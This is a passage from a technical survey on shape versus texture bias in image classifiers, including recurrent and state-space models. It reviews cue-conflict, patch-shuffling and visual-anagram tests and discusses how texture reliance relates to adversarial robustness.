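Here $F$ is the response of a deep layer in a trained convolutional network and preserves the layout of the object. $G_l$ measures how strongly each pair of filters in layer $l$ responds together, summed over all positions, so it keeps the patterns of the texture but not their locations. The constants $a$ and $b$ set the balance between layout and texture.

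Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 images this way, using only source pictures that all four of their test networks had classified correctly. People saw each image for 0.3 seconds, followed by a noise pattern, and clicked on one of 16 icons. The score is

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t},$$

where $n_s$ is the number of images that get the shape's label and $n_t$ the number that get the texture's label. Images that get any other label don't count.

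In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019), a ResNet-50 assigned the shape's label to 117 of every 1,000 cue-conflict images, the texture's label to 484 and some other label to 399. Its shape bias was therefore 117/(117 + 484), or 19.5 percent.

In the original experiment, people had a shape bias of 95.9 percent, compared with 22.1 percent for ResNet-50. The other networks ranged from 17.2 percent for VGG-16 to 42.9 percent for AlexNet. Geirhos and colleagues then replaced the texture of every ImageNet picture with the style of a random painting and trained a ResNet-50 on the altered pictures. This network's shape bias was 81 percent, so the architecture doesn't prevent a network from favouring shape.

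### What the shape-bias score hides

The score ignores images for which the network picks neither label, so it measures preference, not skill. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network that picks the shape's label for 8 percent of images and the texture's for 2 percent. Its shape bias is 80 percent, the same as for a network that picks them for 80 and 20 percent. The score can also rise because a network has become worse at recognising textures. When Kim and colleagues reduced the numerical precision of ResNets from 32 bits to 2, accuracy on ordinary photographs fell but shape bias rose. A tester should report both counts along with the ratio, especially for a small recurrent network that recognises few photographs.

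The measured shape bias also depends on which labels the classifier can choose from. Kim and colleagues tested many convolutional networks on cue-conflict images. When the networks chose from all thousand ImageNet classes, the top label matched the shape for 4 percent of images on average and the texture for 21 percent. When they chose only from the test's own categories, the figures were 20 and 30 percent. From these averages, the shape bias would be 16 percent with all thousand classes and 40 percent with the restricted list.

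Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise three objections to the images and the human test:

- The texture cue also carries colours and pieces of outline.
- Style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, so the texture covers much more of the image than the shape does.
- People answered by clicking on icons that showed outlines, which may have steered them towards shape.

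Good evidence supports the objection about the background. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) reports that shape bias rose in every model as the background texture became weaker. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) removed the background texture completely and tested 86 networks. This raised shape bias about as much as training on stylised pictures does, even though the networks had not changed.

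The effect of the icons is less clear. Burgert and colleagues used written category names, but their experiment had no conflicting cues, so it can't show how much the icons mattered.

Kim and colleagues also asked 88 people to name either the shape or the texture in individual images. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement at chance. On cue-conflict images, kappa was 0.73 for shapes and 0.29 for textures. A network's failure to name a texture is hard to interpret if people can't agree on what the texture is.

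Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, puts shape and texture in separate images. It has ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglass, and ten that they recognise mainly by texture, such as brain coral, with 300 source pictures each. The score for either cue is the mean reciprocal rank of the correct class:

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

An image adds 1 to the sum if the network ranks the correct class first, 0.5 if second and 0.01 if hundredth. Texture preference is the texture score divided by the sum of both scores. For ResNet-50 it was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on cue-conflict images.

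That near-even balance depends on the choice of classes, because the shape images and texture images come from different classes. The same network would have looked more shape-based if the textures had been harder to recognise. Convolutional networks still recognised more of the texture images than the shape images, 63 percent against 46 percent on average. Testing a network on images with only one cue can show whether it can use that cue, but can't show which cue it would follow if shape and texture conflicted.

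### Classifiers that read only small patches

If texture is enough to identify most objects, a network should do well on ImageNet without ever combining distant parts of a picture. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a network with exactly this limitation. Their BagNet is a ResNet-50 with many of its 3-by-3 filters replaced by 1-by-1 filters, so each output of the last convolutional layer depends on a patch only 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. The network scores every class from each patch $P_i$ and averages the results:

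$$z_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_c^\top f(P_i)$$

An average doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so rearranging the patches wouldn't change the scores. An object's outline can contribute only through fragments that fit inside a patch.

Brendel and Bethge measured top-5 accuracy, the share of pictures whose correct class is among the network's five highest scores. The network reached 87.6 percent with 33-pixel patches and 80.5 percent with 17-pixel patches. The 17-pixel result is about AlexNet's level, although each patch covers only 0.6 percent of the picture. In tests by Geirhos and colleagues, the 9-pixel version reached 70.0 percent and an ordinary ResNet-50 reached 92.9 percent.

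Local evidence is therefore enough to classify most ImageNet pictures, but an ordinary ResNet-50 may still use more. A BagNet can use only local evidence, whereas ResNet-50 can also learn from the arrangement of the parts, and two networks can reach similar accuracy in different ways. Geirhos and colleagues trained both kinds on their stylised pictures, in which local texture no longer predicts the class. ResNet-50 reached 79.0 percent top-5 accuracy, while the 9-pixel BagNet reached only 10.0 percent. ResNet-50 can evidently learn to combine evidence over longer distances when the training pictures require it.

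To find out how far ordinary networks behave like BagNets, Brendel and Bethge blanked several separated patches of a picture, first one at a time and then all together. If $\delta_i$ is the change that blanks patch $i$, a BagNet's score for a class satisfies

$$z(x) - z\Big(x+\sum_i \delta_i\Big) = \sum_i \big[z(x) - z(x+\delta_i)\big]$$

as long as the patches are far enough apart. VGG-16 came close to this for parts more than 30 pixels apart, but deeper and more accurate networks deviated more. VGG-16 also kept 79.4 percent accuracy on pictures whose parts a texture-synthesis program had scrambled, compared with 90.1 percent on the originals. VGG-16 thus works much like a BagNet, but the similarity is weaker in the networks that replaced it.

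Also, local evidence isn't always texture. The patches that gave BagNets the most evidence included birds' beaks and the lettering on book covers. For the tench, a large fish, these patches often showed the fingers of the person holding it.

### Shuffling and removing patches

Patch shuffling works on any trained classifier and needs no special images. The tester cuts each test image into a grid, shuffles the pieces, and records how accuracy falls as the grid gets finer. *Hardwiring ViT Patch Selectivity into CNNs using Patch Mixing* (2023) uses 4, 16, 64 and 196 pieces, which are 112, 56, 28 and 16 pixels wide in a 224-pixel-wide image. A classifier that ignores the arrangement of large parts should lose little accuracy on the coarser grids.

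In patch removal, the tester sets a growing share of the image's patches to zero. *MixPro* (2023) describes removing patches at random, from the main object, or from the background, with an attention map from another network showing which patches belong to the object. *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021) used removal and shuffling together. *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation* (2021) describes a variant that avoids large black areas by covering the centre of the image with patches from its border.

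Removing parts of an image tests how well a classifier performs without them. A classifier that counts patches of fur and one that recognises a cat from part of its outline could both do well, so the result is weak evidence about reliance on texture unless the tester combines it with another test.

Shuffling can mislead because it also cuts through local patterns. With a 6-by-6 grid, the pieces of a 224-pixel picture are about 37 pixels wide. A randomly placed 33-pixel window fits inside a single piece only about 2 percent of the time, compared with about 61 percent for a 9-pixel window. Most of the patches that a 33-pixel BagNet processes would therefore contain a cut, and its accuracy could fall sharply even though it ignores arrangement by design.

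The cuts also create false edges. Burgert and colleagues measured their effect by copying the two-pixel-wide seams of a shuffled picture onto the unshuffled original. With an 8-by-8 grid, a ResNet-50 with basic training scored 54 percent with the seams alone and 7 percent after shuffling. One with a more modern training recipe scored 55 and 34 percent, so most of its loss appeared without shuffling.

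The seams created by shuffling an image's pieces affect some designs more than others. A vision transformer with 16-pixel patches already divides the image along the same lines as a shuffle into 196 pieces, so the shuffle changes only the positions of its inputs. The same applies to the patches that Vision-LSTM reads. Many of a convolutional network's filters cross the seams, which could make the network look more dependent on arrangement than it is.

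### Training data or architecture

Hermann and colleagues traced texture bias mainly to the training images and how engineers alter them during training. They first trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to classify images with conflicting shape and texture by one cue or the other. In the cleanest version, each image showed a large letter made of small copies of another letter, so both cues came from the same alphabet. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones.

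Standard ImageNet training cuts a random region out of each picture, sometimes only 8 percent of its area, and enlarges it. The crop often loses the object's outline but keeps its texture. When Hermann and colleagues always used the centre of the picture instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5 to 28.4 percent, although its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6 to 70.7 percent. In another series, they went back to random crops and added one change after another:

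| Training | Shape's label | Texture's label | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| + colour distortion | 15.3% | 44.2% | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| + blur | 17.2% | 38.8% | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| + noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| + crops of at least 64% of the picture | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| + alterations to more of the pictures | 33.3% | 27.1% | 55.2% | 72.0% |
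| + three times as much training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

The last network chose the shape's label more than three times as often as the first, so its higher score doesn't come only from getting worse at recognizing texture. The training goal mattered less. A ResNet-50 that learned its features without labels, using SimCLR, had a shape bias of 37.0 percent, compared with 40.4 percent for one that learned from labels with the same image alterations.

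Hermann and colleagues also tested architecture by comparing a ResNet-50 with a version that replaced every convolution with attention. Shape bias was 23.2 percent with convolution and 20.2 percent with attention. However, each attention operation covered a window only seven positions wide, so the attention version still combined information locally. *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* (2022) reports that RepLKNet, a convolutional network with filters up to 31 positions wide, had a much higher shape bias than a version with 3-by-3 filters, which scored about the same as ResNet-152. Architecture therefore affects texture bias, but the distance over which a network combines information may matter more than whether it uses convolution.

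A network with a low shape bias may still contain information about shape. Hermann and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the output of ResNet-50's last convolutional layers. It identified the shape in 66.2 percent of cue-conflict images and the texture in 80.9 percent. Random guessing would be correct 6.25 percent of the time.

### Suppressing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues suppressed one cue at a time in ordinary pictures, rather than making cues conflict, and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 800 ImageNet pictures from 16 categories, mostly ones that a ResNet-50 had classified very confidently. They suppressed global shape with a 3-by-3 shuffle and local shape with a 6-by-6 shuffle. They suppressed texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges, and colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. Each of the 20 human participants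 saw only one version of each picture, for 0.2 seconds.

The table shows accuracy as a share of accuracy on the original pictures.

| Classifier | 3×3 shuffle | 6×6 shuffle | Smoothed texture | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
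| ConvNeXt | 94% | 61% | 91% | 96% |
| ViT | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP ViT | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks have no inherent texture bias and rely mainly on local shape. The difference between the two ResNet-50s suggests that training matters a great deal. EfficientNet did badly on the 6-by-6 shuffle despite a modern training recipe, so training isn't the only factor.

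Their conclusion about texture is less secure because the alterations differed in strength. By their measurements, a bilateral filter nearly identical to the one they tested left about 52 percent of the fine detail, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left only about 18 percent of the edge structure. A network could depend heavily on texture and still work with half of it. In a test on all thousand ImageNet classes, ResNet-50 kept an average of 62 percent of its accuracy after smoothing, compared with 80 percent on 16 categories. Fine detail probably matters more when a network has to tell similar breeds apart. But the 6-by-6 shuffle left only 24 percent of its accuracy, and 88 percent of the classes depended more on local shape than on texture by this measure.

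Part of the dispute is about what counts as texture. Geirhos and colleagues count a picture full of bottles as a texture, though each bottle has a shape. Burgert and colleagues reserve the word for repetitive patterns and fine surface detail. ResNet-50 kept 83 percent of its accuracy when images were cut into pieces about 75 pixels wide and shuffled, but lost most of it when the pieces were 37 pixels wide. Much of the evidence it uses is therefore local, whether or not it counts as texture. People kept 97 percent of their accuracy with the larger pieces, so recognizing these pictures evidently doesn't require an intact outline.

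Changing a picture's colours can fool a classifier even though converting it to greyscale has little effect. Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, tried up to 1,000 random shifts in hue and saturation on each CIFAR-10 picture, and VGG16's accuracy fell from 93.6 to 5.7 percent.

### Visual anagrams

A visual anagram is a set of picture pieces that can be arranged to show either of two different objects. Doshi and colleagues used anagrams to test whether networks recognise the arrangement of a whole object. Each of their anagrams has 16 square pieces, which might form a wolf in one order and an elephant in the other.

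They made the pieces with a diffusion model, which creates a picture by removing noise in many steps. At each step, the model estimated the noise to remove for a wolf in the first arrangement and for an elephant in the second. They combined the two estimates, so the pieces gradually came to fit both animals.

The test has 72 pairs of images and nine animal categories. A network $f$ gets credit only if it labels both images in a pair correctly:

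$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i^{(1)})=y_i^{(1)} \text{ and } f(x_i^{(2)})=y_i^{(2)}\big]$$

Guessing would give 1/81, or 1.2 percent. Becoming worse at recognising texture can't raise this score by itself, as it can with shape bias.

| Network | Pairs with both images correct |
|---|---|
| BagNet, 9-, 17- and 33-pixel patches | 2.8%, 1.4%, 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 16.7% |
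| ViT-B/16, trained with class labels | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14, features learned without labels | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, trained on pictures with text | 77.8% |
| EVA-CLIP G/14, trained on pictures with text | 77.8% |

The gap between ResNet-50 and the label-trained ViT is only five pairs and could easily be due to chance. SigLIP's lead over that ViT is far too large to be due to chance, even though both are about 75 percent accurate on ImageNet. The low BagNet scores suggest that patterns along the seams between pieces are not enough to solve the task.

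The style of the images may explain part of the differences. They look like black paintings on a grey background, while ResNet-50 was trained on ImageNet photographs. SigLIP and EVA-CLIP were trained on much larger and more varied collections, so they may simply be better at recognising painted animals. Testing the models on ordinary paintings of the same nine animals in the same style, as a control, would show how much this matters.

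Doshi and colleagues also ran an experiment that this problem affects less, because they altered a single network, the vision transformer DINOv2. The anagram score fell sharply when they let patches in the middle layers draw only on neighbours one or two patches away, but it hardly changed when they blocked those neighbours and kept the distant patches. DINOv2 therefore needs long-range connections to solve the anagrams.

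Across the 86 networks, the anagram score and shape bias correlated at 0.64, so each accounts for only about 41 percent of the variation in the other. Training on stylised pictures and adversarial training both raised shape bias but barely changed the anagram score. Kim and colleagues similarly found that adversarially trained ResNet-50s favoured shape more on cue-conflict images but showed no significant change on REFINED-BIAS. A rise in shape bias after adversarial training is therefore poor evidence that a network has learned to recognise whole objects.

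### Where current models stand

A high shape bias is no longer unusual. Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) reported in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* that their model matched human shape bias more closely than earlier models had. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) tested image generators as classifiers and measured a shape bias of 99 percent for Imagen, 93 percent for Stable Diffusion and 92 percent for Parti, compared with 96 percent for people. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) also found that generative models rely more on shape than traditional convolutional networks do, but that the balance between shape and texture varies greatly across object categories.

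*Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) reports that, for models that answer questions about pictures, the wording of the prompt can shift answers towards shape or texture with little effect on accuracy. Neutral prompts often gave results close to those of prompts that favoured shape. A tester comparing such models has to use the same prompt for all of them.

In the 2026 tests by Kim and colleagues, all six OpenCLIP and DINOv2 models preferred shape on REFINED-BIAS, but two of the three OpenCLIP models had no significant preference on cue-conflict images. In the tests by Burgert and colleagues, CLIP did about as well as people after the 6-by-6 shuffle. The best models in the anagram test came close to the human score. These models usually differ from ResNet-50 in both design and training. But SigLIP ViT-B/16 and the label-trained ViT-B/16 have nearly the same design,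 so the 54-point gap between their anagram scores must come mostly from training and the way each model chooses its label.

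## Texture reliance in recurrent classifiers and its link to adversarial weakness

Researchers have run cue-conflict and anagram tests mainly on convolutional networks and transformers. Tatsunami and Taki, Du and colleagues, and Malik and colleagues used neither on their recurrent classifiers, and there seems to be no published shape-bias score for an LSTM or state-space image classifier. The closest result is for CORnet-S, a convolutional network that passes its activations through the same layers several times. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) compared which images classifiers and people got wrong, and found that CORnet-S's errors were much like ResNet-50's and unlike people's.

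The other evidence on recurrent classifiers comes from tests on sketches, shuffled pictures, and pictures with missing parts or altered backgrounds. Most of it concerns VMamba, which also contains convolutions.

### Shuffled pictures

Malik and colleagues also cut 5,000 of the easier ImageNet pictures into equal pieces and shuffled the pieces. The table shows accuracy over all thousand classes, where random guessing would give 0.1 percent.

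| Network | Intact | 4 pieces | 16 pieces | 64 pieces | 256 pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 96.7% | 90.8% | 67.1% | 10.9% | 1.1% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 97.2% | 95.6% | 90.0% | 63.3% | 7.6% |
| Swin-T | 97.2% | 95.4% | 90.7% | 76.6% | 25.8% |
| VMamba-T | 97.4% | 95.8% | 91.7% | 73.7% | 15.5% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 97.8% | 96.7% | 93.1% | 69.4% | 8.0% |
| Swin-B | 97.6% | 96.3% | 92.8% | 80.1% | 21.1% |
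| VMamba-B | 98.0% | 96.9% | 94.3% | 80.8% | 22.5% |

Malik and colleagues describe VMamba's scores as resilience to disturbed structure, but a classifier that decides mostly from small patches would also score well on this test. Cutting an image into 64 pieces, each 28 pixels wide, removes the object's outline, yet VMamba-B kept 82 percent of its accuracy. In the tests by Burgert and colleagues, people kept 76 percent of theirs, with larger pieces and only 16 categories to choose from. The image sets differ, but small pieces evidently contain enough information for VMamba to identify most objects.

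This shows that reading a picture as a sequence hasn't made VMamba depend on the whole object. If anything, VMamba-B needs the arrangement less than ConvNeXt-B does. VMamba may still use arrangement when the picture is intact.

The 11-point gap between those two at 64 pieces may be partly due to the cuts. In the first stage of both networks, each position is 4 pixels wide, so a piece is 7 positions wide. ConvNeXt's filters there are also 7 positions wide, so a filter fits inside a single piece at only one position in 49. VMamba's 3-by-3 filters fit at 25 positions in 49, although its scans run across the cuts. Swin computes attention within windows 7 positions wide, and in every other layer these windows coincide with the pieces. Copying the seams onto unshuffled pictures, as Burgert and colleagues did, would show how much of each network's loss comes from the cuts alone.

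ResNet-50's collapse is even weaker evidence about convolution, because engineers usually train the newer networks differently. Tatsunami and Taki's training recipe for Sequencer is typical. It makes 300 passes over the data, blends pairs of pictures, pastes rectangles from one picture into another and blanks out random rectangles. This training exposes a network to many cuts and gaps before anyone tests it. Such differences in training also explain why Burgert and colleagues' two ResNet-50s differed greatly in their tolerance of shuffling. ConvNeXt is therefore a much fairer comparison for VMamba than ResNet-50.

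### VMamba against Swin

Du and colleagues ran the same kind of test and reached the opposite conclusion about VMamba, finding that shuffling hurt it more than it hurt Swin. The tiny and small VMambas fell behind once the grid was finer than 2 by 2, and the accuracy of the base models dropped sharply beyond 4 by 4.

The two studies differ more in their wording than in their numbers. In the results from Malik and colleagues, VMamba-T led Swin-T by at most one point up to 32 pieces, then trailed it by 3 points at 64 pieces and 10 at 256. VMamba-S also trailed Swin-S at 64 pieces. Only the base model stayed ahead throughout, and its lead at 64 pieces was 0.7 points. These results only weakly support calling VMamba more resilient than Swin.

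Du and colleagues probably tested an older version of VMamba, which can affect the results. When Malik and colleagues tested both versions of the tiny model on images with distracting backgrounds, the older one scored almost 5 points lower. The image sets may also have contributed, since a network can lose more confidence on an easy image before its answer changes.

The two studies' results for removed patches agree. Malik and colleagues write that Swin did better only under extreme loss, but in their table it beat the VMamba of the same size at every level of random removal, from 10 to 90 percent of the picture. The next table shows accuracy with half of the picture set to zero.

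| Network | Random half, 16-pixel patches | Random half, 8-pixel patches | Most salient half |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2.4% | 0.6% | 44.8% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 88.8% | 58.1% | 92.6% |
| VMamba-B | 90.9% | 58.3% | 92.7% |
| ViT-B | 89.2% | 40.0% | 85.3% |
| Swin-B | 93.3% | 88.4% | 93.0% |

ConvNeXt did no better than VMamba when patches were missing, even though it has no scan. The loss can therefore be explained without the interrupted scan that Du and colleagues suggest as the cause in VMamba. A more likely explanation is how each design mixes neighbouring positions. Swin starts from 4-pixel patches, so an 8-pixel hole removes some patches completely and leaves the others intact. Attention can then give the blank patches little weight, whereas a convolution applies the same weights whether or not neighbouring positions are blank. ViT-B also uses attention, but its patches are 16 pixels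 wide, so when half of the 8-pixel squares are missing, only about one patch in sixteen is undamaged.

The last column is odd because removing the most salient half of a picture hurt ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-B and VMamba-B less than removing a random half. The salient patches tend to lie together, so removing them leaves large undamaged areas, while random removal puts holes and false edges across the whole picture. For these networks, the random-removal score seems to measure tolerance of scattered holes at least as much as any use of the object.

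Du and colleagues also removed the same number of pixels individually instead of in whole patches, and VMamba did better than Swin in that test. When the missing pixels equalled about 100 of the 196 patches, VMamba's accuracy was still 30 to 40 points lower than with whole patches missing. Du and colleagues conclude that VMamba has a broader receptive field than Swin and averages information over more of the picture. The test is weak evidence for this conclusion, because blanking single pixels also adds fine noise across the picture, and VMamba may simply tolerate noise better.

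To test the scan itself, Malik and colleagues removed more and more pixels from each patch along a scanning direction. VMamba and ConvNeXt both performed better than ViT and Swin. VMamba also scans every route in reverse, so the patches that come last on one route come first on another. This may protect it, although ConvNeXt did well without any scan.

### Sketches and misleading backgrounds

A sketch keeps an object's outline but removes most of its colour and surface texture. On a set of sketches of the ImageNet classes, Tatsunami and Taki report 35.8 percent accuracy for Sequencer2D-L and 37.1 percent for ConvNeXt-S, which has a similar number of weights. A smaller Sequencer2D and ConvNeXt scored 33.4 and 33.8 percent, respectively. Malik and colleagues report 34.0, 37.0 and 38.5 percent for the three sizes of VMamba, and 34.0, 37.2 and 38.2 percent for the matching ConvNeXts.

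So neither LSTMs nor state-space layers make a network noticeably better than ConvNeXt at recognising outlines. All of these networks were trained on photographs, and unfamiliar style could account for much of their error, as it could in the silhouette tests by Geirhos and colleagues. But it would affect both families, and they still performed almost equally well.

The background tests that separated the two VMamba versions come closer to measuring distraction by texture. They use ImageNet-E, a set of photographs with edited backgrounds, object sizes and positions. The tests keep the object intact and give the background a simple or intricate texture. The hardest version uses a background optimised to mislead a classifier.

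| Network | Original | Intricate background | Optimised background |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.6% | 86.8% | 73.0% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 96.1% | 90.0% | 76.9% |
| Swin-T | 95.3% | 88.8% | 71.5% |
| VMamba-T, older | 95.7% | 89.3% | 70.4% |
| VMamba-T, newer | 95.8% | 89.9% | 75.2% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 96.4% | 91.5% | 80.4% |
| VMamba-B, newer | 96.4% | 91.3% | 77.3% |

The newer VMamba lost slightly more accuracy than ConvNeXt on the optimised backgrounds, and about as much on those that were only intricate. On a different set, with textured backgrounds made by an image generator, VMamba-T scored 86.8 percent and ConvNeXt-T 87.4. Background texture misleads both networks to nearly the same degree. These tests do not show whether the networks recognise the object by its shape or its surface, since the images preserve both.

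A cue-conflict test of VMamba-T and ConvNeXt-T would address that directly and be easy to run. If a network picks one of the two cues on about 770 of the 1,280 images and has a shape bias near 20 percent, the standard error is about 1.4 points, so a difference of 4 points between the two networks would be just large enough to detect. The true error is larger because the images reuse 160 objects and 48 textures and so aren't independent. A small difference would therefore be inconclusive, but a difference of about 20 points, like the one between ResNet-50 and AlexNet, would be obvious.

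### Which frequencies an attack exploits

An image can be written as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies describe gradual changes in brightness across the picture, and high frequencies describe fine detail. Malik and colleagues restricted PGD to one band at a time by filtering the perturbation:

$$\delta = D^{-1}\big(M \odot D(\delta')\big)$$

Here $D$ is the discrete cosine transform, which turns pixels into frequencies, and the mask $M$ keeps only the chosen band. The table shows accuracy under attack.

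| Network | Low band, 16/255 | High band, 1/255 | High band, 4/255 | High band, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 87.9% | 72.7% | 28.7% | 10.8% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 91.7% | 65.0% | 23.0% | 4.6% |
| Swin-B | 93.3% | 61.0% | 24.7% | 4.3% |
| VMamba-B | 92.2% | 66.6% | 27.7% | 4.8% |
| ViT-B | 77.3% | 85.7% | 46.5% | 16.3% |

VMamba-B's results are close to ConvNeXt-B's in both bands. ViT-B has the opposite profile, being weaker at low frequencies and stronger at high ones. On this measure, too, VMamba resembles a modern convolutional network more than a plain transformer.

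High frequencies carry both fine texture and sharp edges, including the object's outline, so the high-frequency results do not prove that attacks work by altering texture. High-frequency changes alone also do not account for the attack's full effect. At 4/255, VMamba-B kept 27.7 percent accuracy when the attack was limited to high frequencies, 96.6 percent when it was limited to low ones, and 0.4 percent when it could use both.

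The low-frequency attack was probably also weaker than it could have been. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 87.7 to 87.9 percent when the budget grew from 12/255 to 16/255. True robust accuracy can't rise with the budget, so the attack must have missed some perturbations that cause errors.

### Features that predict the class but break easily

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that adversarial examples arise because networks learn patterns that predict the class even on new pictures but can be reversed by a small perturbation. This explanation doesn't depend on texture.

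Suppose there are two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. A feature is any function $f$ that turns a picture into a number, scaled to average zero. It is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\, f(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if this remains true after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to each picture:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

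A fragile feature meets the first condition but not the second. The weighted sum of pixels that Goodfellow and colleagues analysed can be such a feature. Ordinary training rewards any feature that predicts the label, including fragile ones.

To show that networks learn fragile features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look wrong to people:

1. They took a CIFAR-10 training picture, such as a dog, and chose a different class, such as cat.
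2. They changed the picture slightly until an ordinarily trained network called it a cat.
3. They labelled the altered picture "cat", although it still looked like a dog.
4. After doing this for the whole training set, they trained a new network on the result and tested it on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

The perturbations had a Euclidean length of 0.5, or about 2.3/255 per pixel value if spread evenly. The new network classified 63.3 percent of the ordinary test pictures correctly, compared with 10 percent for guessing. It had learned to recognise real cats even though it was trained on perturbed pictures of dogs labelled "cat", so the perturbations must have contained patterns that occur in real cats.

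A stricter version always used the next class in the list as the new label, so every dog was labeled "frog". A network that learned what people see in those pictures would label real dogs as frogs and get almost everything wrong, but the network trained on this set reached 43.7 percent accuracy.

Some adversarial examples don't fit this account. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed perturbations that fooled one network but didn't transfer to others. A new network trained on them in the same way learned nothing useful about real pictures. Fragile features therefore explain many adversarial examples, especially those that transfer, but a network can also have errors that other networks don't share.

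Texture and fragility are separate properties. A bird's beak is a small local pattern, but it is too strong for a small perturbation to erase easily, while a faint weighted sum over the whole picture is fragile without being local. Fine, low-contrast texture is probably both local and fragile, so relying on it could contribute to adversarial weakness. The relabelling experiment doesn't show how much it contributes, because the perturbations could have contained fragile features of any kind.

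Ilyas and colleagues experimented on convolutional networks, but their explanation is mainly about the data. If the fragile features are in the pictures, a recurrent network trained on the same pictures should learn some of them too. The transfer of perturbations from ConvNeXt to VMamba is consistent with this. A more direct test would create the "next class" training set by attacking a convolutional network, then train a recurrent classifier on it. If an LSTM that reads CIFAR-10 pictures row by row scored clearly above 10 percent on ordinary test pictures, it would have learned the same fragile features without convolution. A low score would be ambiguous without a comparison to the same LSTM trained on correctly labelled pictures, because it might learn poorly from those too.

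### Whether using shape makes a classifier robust

Adversarial training tends to increase the use of shape, which seems to link shape to robustness. In *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang and Zhu (2019) used style-transferred, oversaturated and patch-shuffled pictures and found that adversarial training made convolutional networks less dependent on texture. This is plausible because an attacker can overwrite faint texture, a fragile feature, within the perturbation budget but can't move a high-contrast outline.

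Newer tests weaken that evidence, because the gain in shape bias on cue-conflict images didn't carry over to the benchmark of Kim and colleagues or to the anagrams of Doshi and colleagues. Adversarial training may make a network rely less on faint texture without teaching it how the parts of an object fit together. The network would then choose the shape's label more often on cue-conflict images because texture influenced it less.

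The other kind of evidence comes from raising shape bias and then measuring robustness. *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025) notes that convolutional networks trained on stylised pictures had a higher shape bias and were more robust to corruptions. Corruptions such as noise or blur aren't chosen to fool a particular network, so tolerating them is a much weaker property than resisting PGD. Stylised training also doesn't expose the network to worst-case perturbations.

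In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) compared 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in their training. They measured adversarial robustness and performance on corrupted images and sketches, and concluded that shape bias and several other biases can't predict generalisation as a whole.

One training method seems to increase both shape bias and adversarial robustness. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) describes networks trained on images that imitate the gradual improvement of human sight from infancy. These networks had a higher shape bias than an adversarially trained network, whose shape bias remained well below that of people, and they resisted attacks better than ordinarily trained networks. But a newborn's view is blurred and low in contrast, so this training hides fine detail early on.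 That could reduce reliance on texture and, separately, on fragile features, in which case the use of shape wouldn't be the cause of the robustness. The paper reports the median of the shape biases for each category, so its scores aren't directly comparable with scores that pool all the images.

The recurrent results don't support a close link between texture reliance and adversarial weakness either. Sequencer2D-L did much better than ConvNeXt-S under a weak PGD attack but slightly worse on sketches. Tatsunami and Taki also list Swin-S, which was within half a point of ConvNeXt-S under that attack but almost 5 points behind it on sketches.

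If reliance on local patterns made networks vulnerable, the ones that tolerate shuffling best should tend to do worst under attack. Across the 16 networks Malik and colleagues tested, however, there is a positive correlation (+0.34) between the rankings by accuracy with 64 shuffled pieces and by accuracy under PGD at 1/255. Some pairs do fit the hypothesis. Swin-T kept 76.6 percent when shuffled and 12.6 percent under attack, while ResNet-50 kept 10.9 and 29.7 percent. But VMamba-B came first on both tests. With so few networks the correlation could be due to chance, and larger models tend to do better on both tests, which pushes it upwards. Still, it gives no sign that texture reliance is the main cause of adversarial weakness.

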